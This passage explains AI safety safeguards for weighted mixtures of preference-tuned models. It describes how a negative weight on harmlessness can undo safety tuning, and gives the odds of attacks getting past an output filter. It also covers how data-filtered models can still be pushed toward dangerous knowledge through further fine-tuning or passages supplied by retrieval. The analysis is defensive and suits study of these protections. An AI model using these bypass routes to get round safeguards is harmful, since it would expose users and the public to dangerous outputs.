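MOD's ideal formula has a similar form, because it raises e to the power of a weighted sum of rewards. A minimum weight on harmlessness therefore limits how easily helpfulness can outweigh harm. With weights of 0.44 on helpfulness and 0.56 on harmlessness, and ignoring the reference model, a harmful answer becomes more likely than a refusal once its advantage in helpfulness is more than 1.27 times its disadvantage in harmlessness. Real reward models usually give scores within a limited range, so few answers may reach the required ratio when it is high. Brennan and colleagues let the stakes grow without limit, so their result describes what weights can guarantee,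 not how often a real system will fail.

### Safeguards that do not depend on the weights

If harmful answers appear at every permitted setting, or a single failure would be unacceptable, the provider needs a safeguard besides the weights. The table compares three options.

| Safeguard | Does it survive a negative weight? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Required minimum on harmlessness during training | Only if nobody can subtract the trained model | A training run, and usually the loss of adjustable weights |
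| Output filter | Yes, but more harmful text reaches it | Another model to run, delays, and some blocked innocent answers |
| Removing dangerous text from the training data | Yes, for knowledge that every component model lacks | Training from scratch, and the loss of some legitimate knowledge |

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents MOPO, a training method that maximises one main objective while keeping each of the others above a minimum. For harmlessness, the minimum applies to the average probability that people would judge the model's response more harmless than a comparison model's. During training, the weight on harmlessness rises when the model falls below the minimum and can never become negative.

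Users don't set weights on the finished model, so nobody can enter a negative one. But if a provider puts it into a mixture like MOD's, a negative weight can reverse its training, as it can for any other component. It is safer to use it in place of the helpful model and keep the weights on the simplex. The corner (1, 0) then puts all the weight on a model already trained to meet a minimum standard.

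That minimum applies only to the average over prompts. With a minimum of 0.6, a model could score 0.63 on 95% of prompts and 0.05 on the other 5%, and still pass. The practical version of MOPO sets each new minimum as a fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved. If the fraction were 0.9 and the model fell to the minimum each time, five updates could lower the standard by 41%. A provider with a fixed safety requirement would need to keep the minimum constant.

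In a test with three objectives, MOPO scored higher than PARM on helpfulness (0.39 versus 0.31) and humour (0.22 versus 0.17) but lower on harmlessness (0.17 versus 0.23). Agnihotri and colleagues describe MOPO's trade-offs as the most balanced, but a provider most concerned about harm might prefer PARM's result.

An output filter is a separate model that reads each response and blocks it if it appears harmful. It does not use the objective weights, so a negative weight cannot reverse it. But the weights still determine how much harmful text it has to catch. In the worked example, a filter that catches 95% of harmful answers reduces the share of harmful requests that succeed from 30% to 1.5% at (1, 0), and from 94.8% to 4.7% at (2, −1). If attempts are independent, a user at (2, −1) has about an even chance of success within 15 attempts.

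The filter's catch rate may also drop when the weights are outside the simplex, if the text no longer resembles the filter's training examples. The auditor should therefore measure the rate at the worst setting. A filter trained on the same data as the harmless model may share its blind spots, so a provider should use different data where possible.

Even an accurate filter blocks more harmless responses than harmful ones when harmful ones are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are harmful, and the filter catches 95% of them but also blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful responses and 999 harmless ones. If the filter checks complete responses, users also cannot read the text as the system writes it. Like a limit on the objective weights, a filter works only on a server that the provider controls.

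**Removing dangerous training data.** Harmlessness tuning leaves a model's dangerous knowledge largely in place, which is why a negative weight can bring it out again. Developers can instead keep that knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in one version used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

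They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of biological text. The filtered models resisted this training for 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred. The test used multiple-choice questions on related but harmless facts, so it measured knowledge rather than the ability to build a weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues did not test weighted mixtures, but a negative weight should not restore facts that every model in the mixture lacks. But a programming model tuned from an unfiltered base could reintroduce those facts with an ordinary positive weight.

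Information in the prompt can also bypass the protection. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could supply what training had left out. Adding circuit breaking, which is tuning that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, made the models much worse at using such passages. But no combination of defences held when the model was both trained further and given a passage. Circuit breaking is also applied after the original training, so a mixture that includes an earlier version of the model might subtract its effect.

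Removing training data does not reliably prevent toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these are general tendencies that don't require precise knowledge. In the two earlier studies they discuss, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety tuning than models trained with it. A provider worried about abusive text therefore still needs a filter.

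The filtering takes little compute, but a developer cannot apply it to a finished model. The strongest version removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set, including some with legitimate uses in biology. O'Brien and colleagues propose that providers give trusted users access to this material through a separate database, while other users have only the filtered model.
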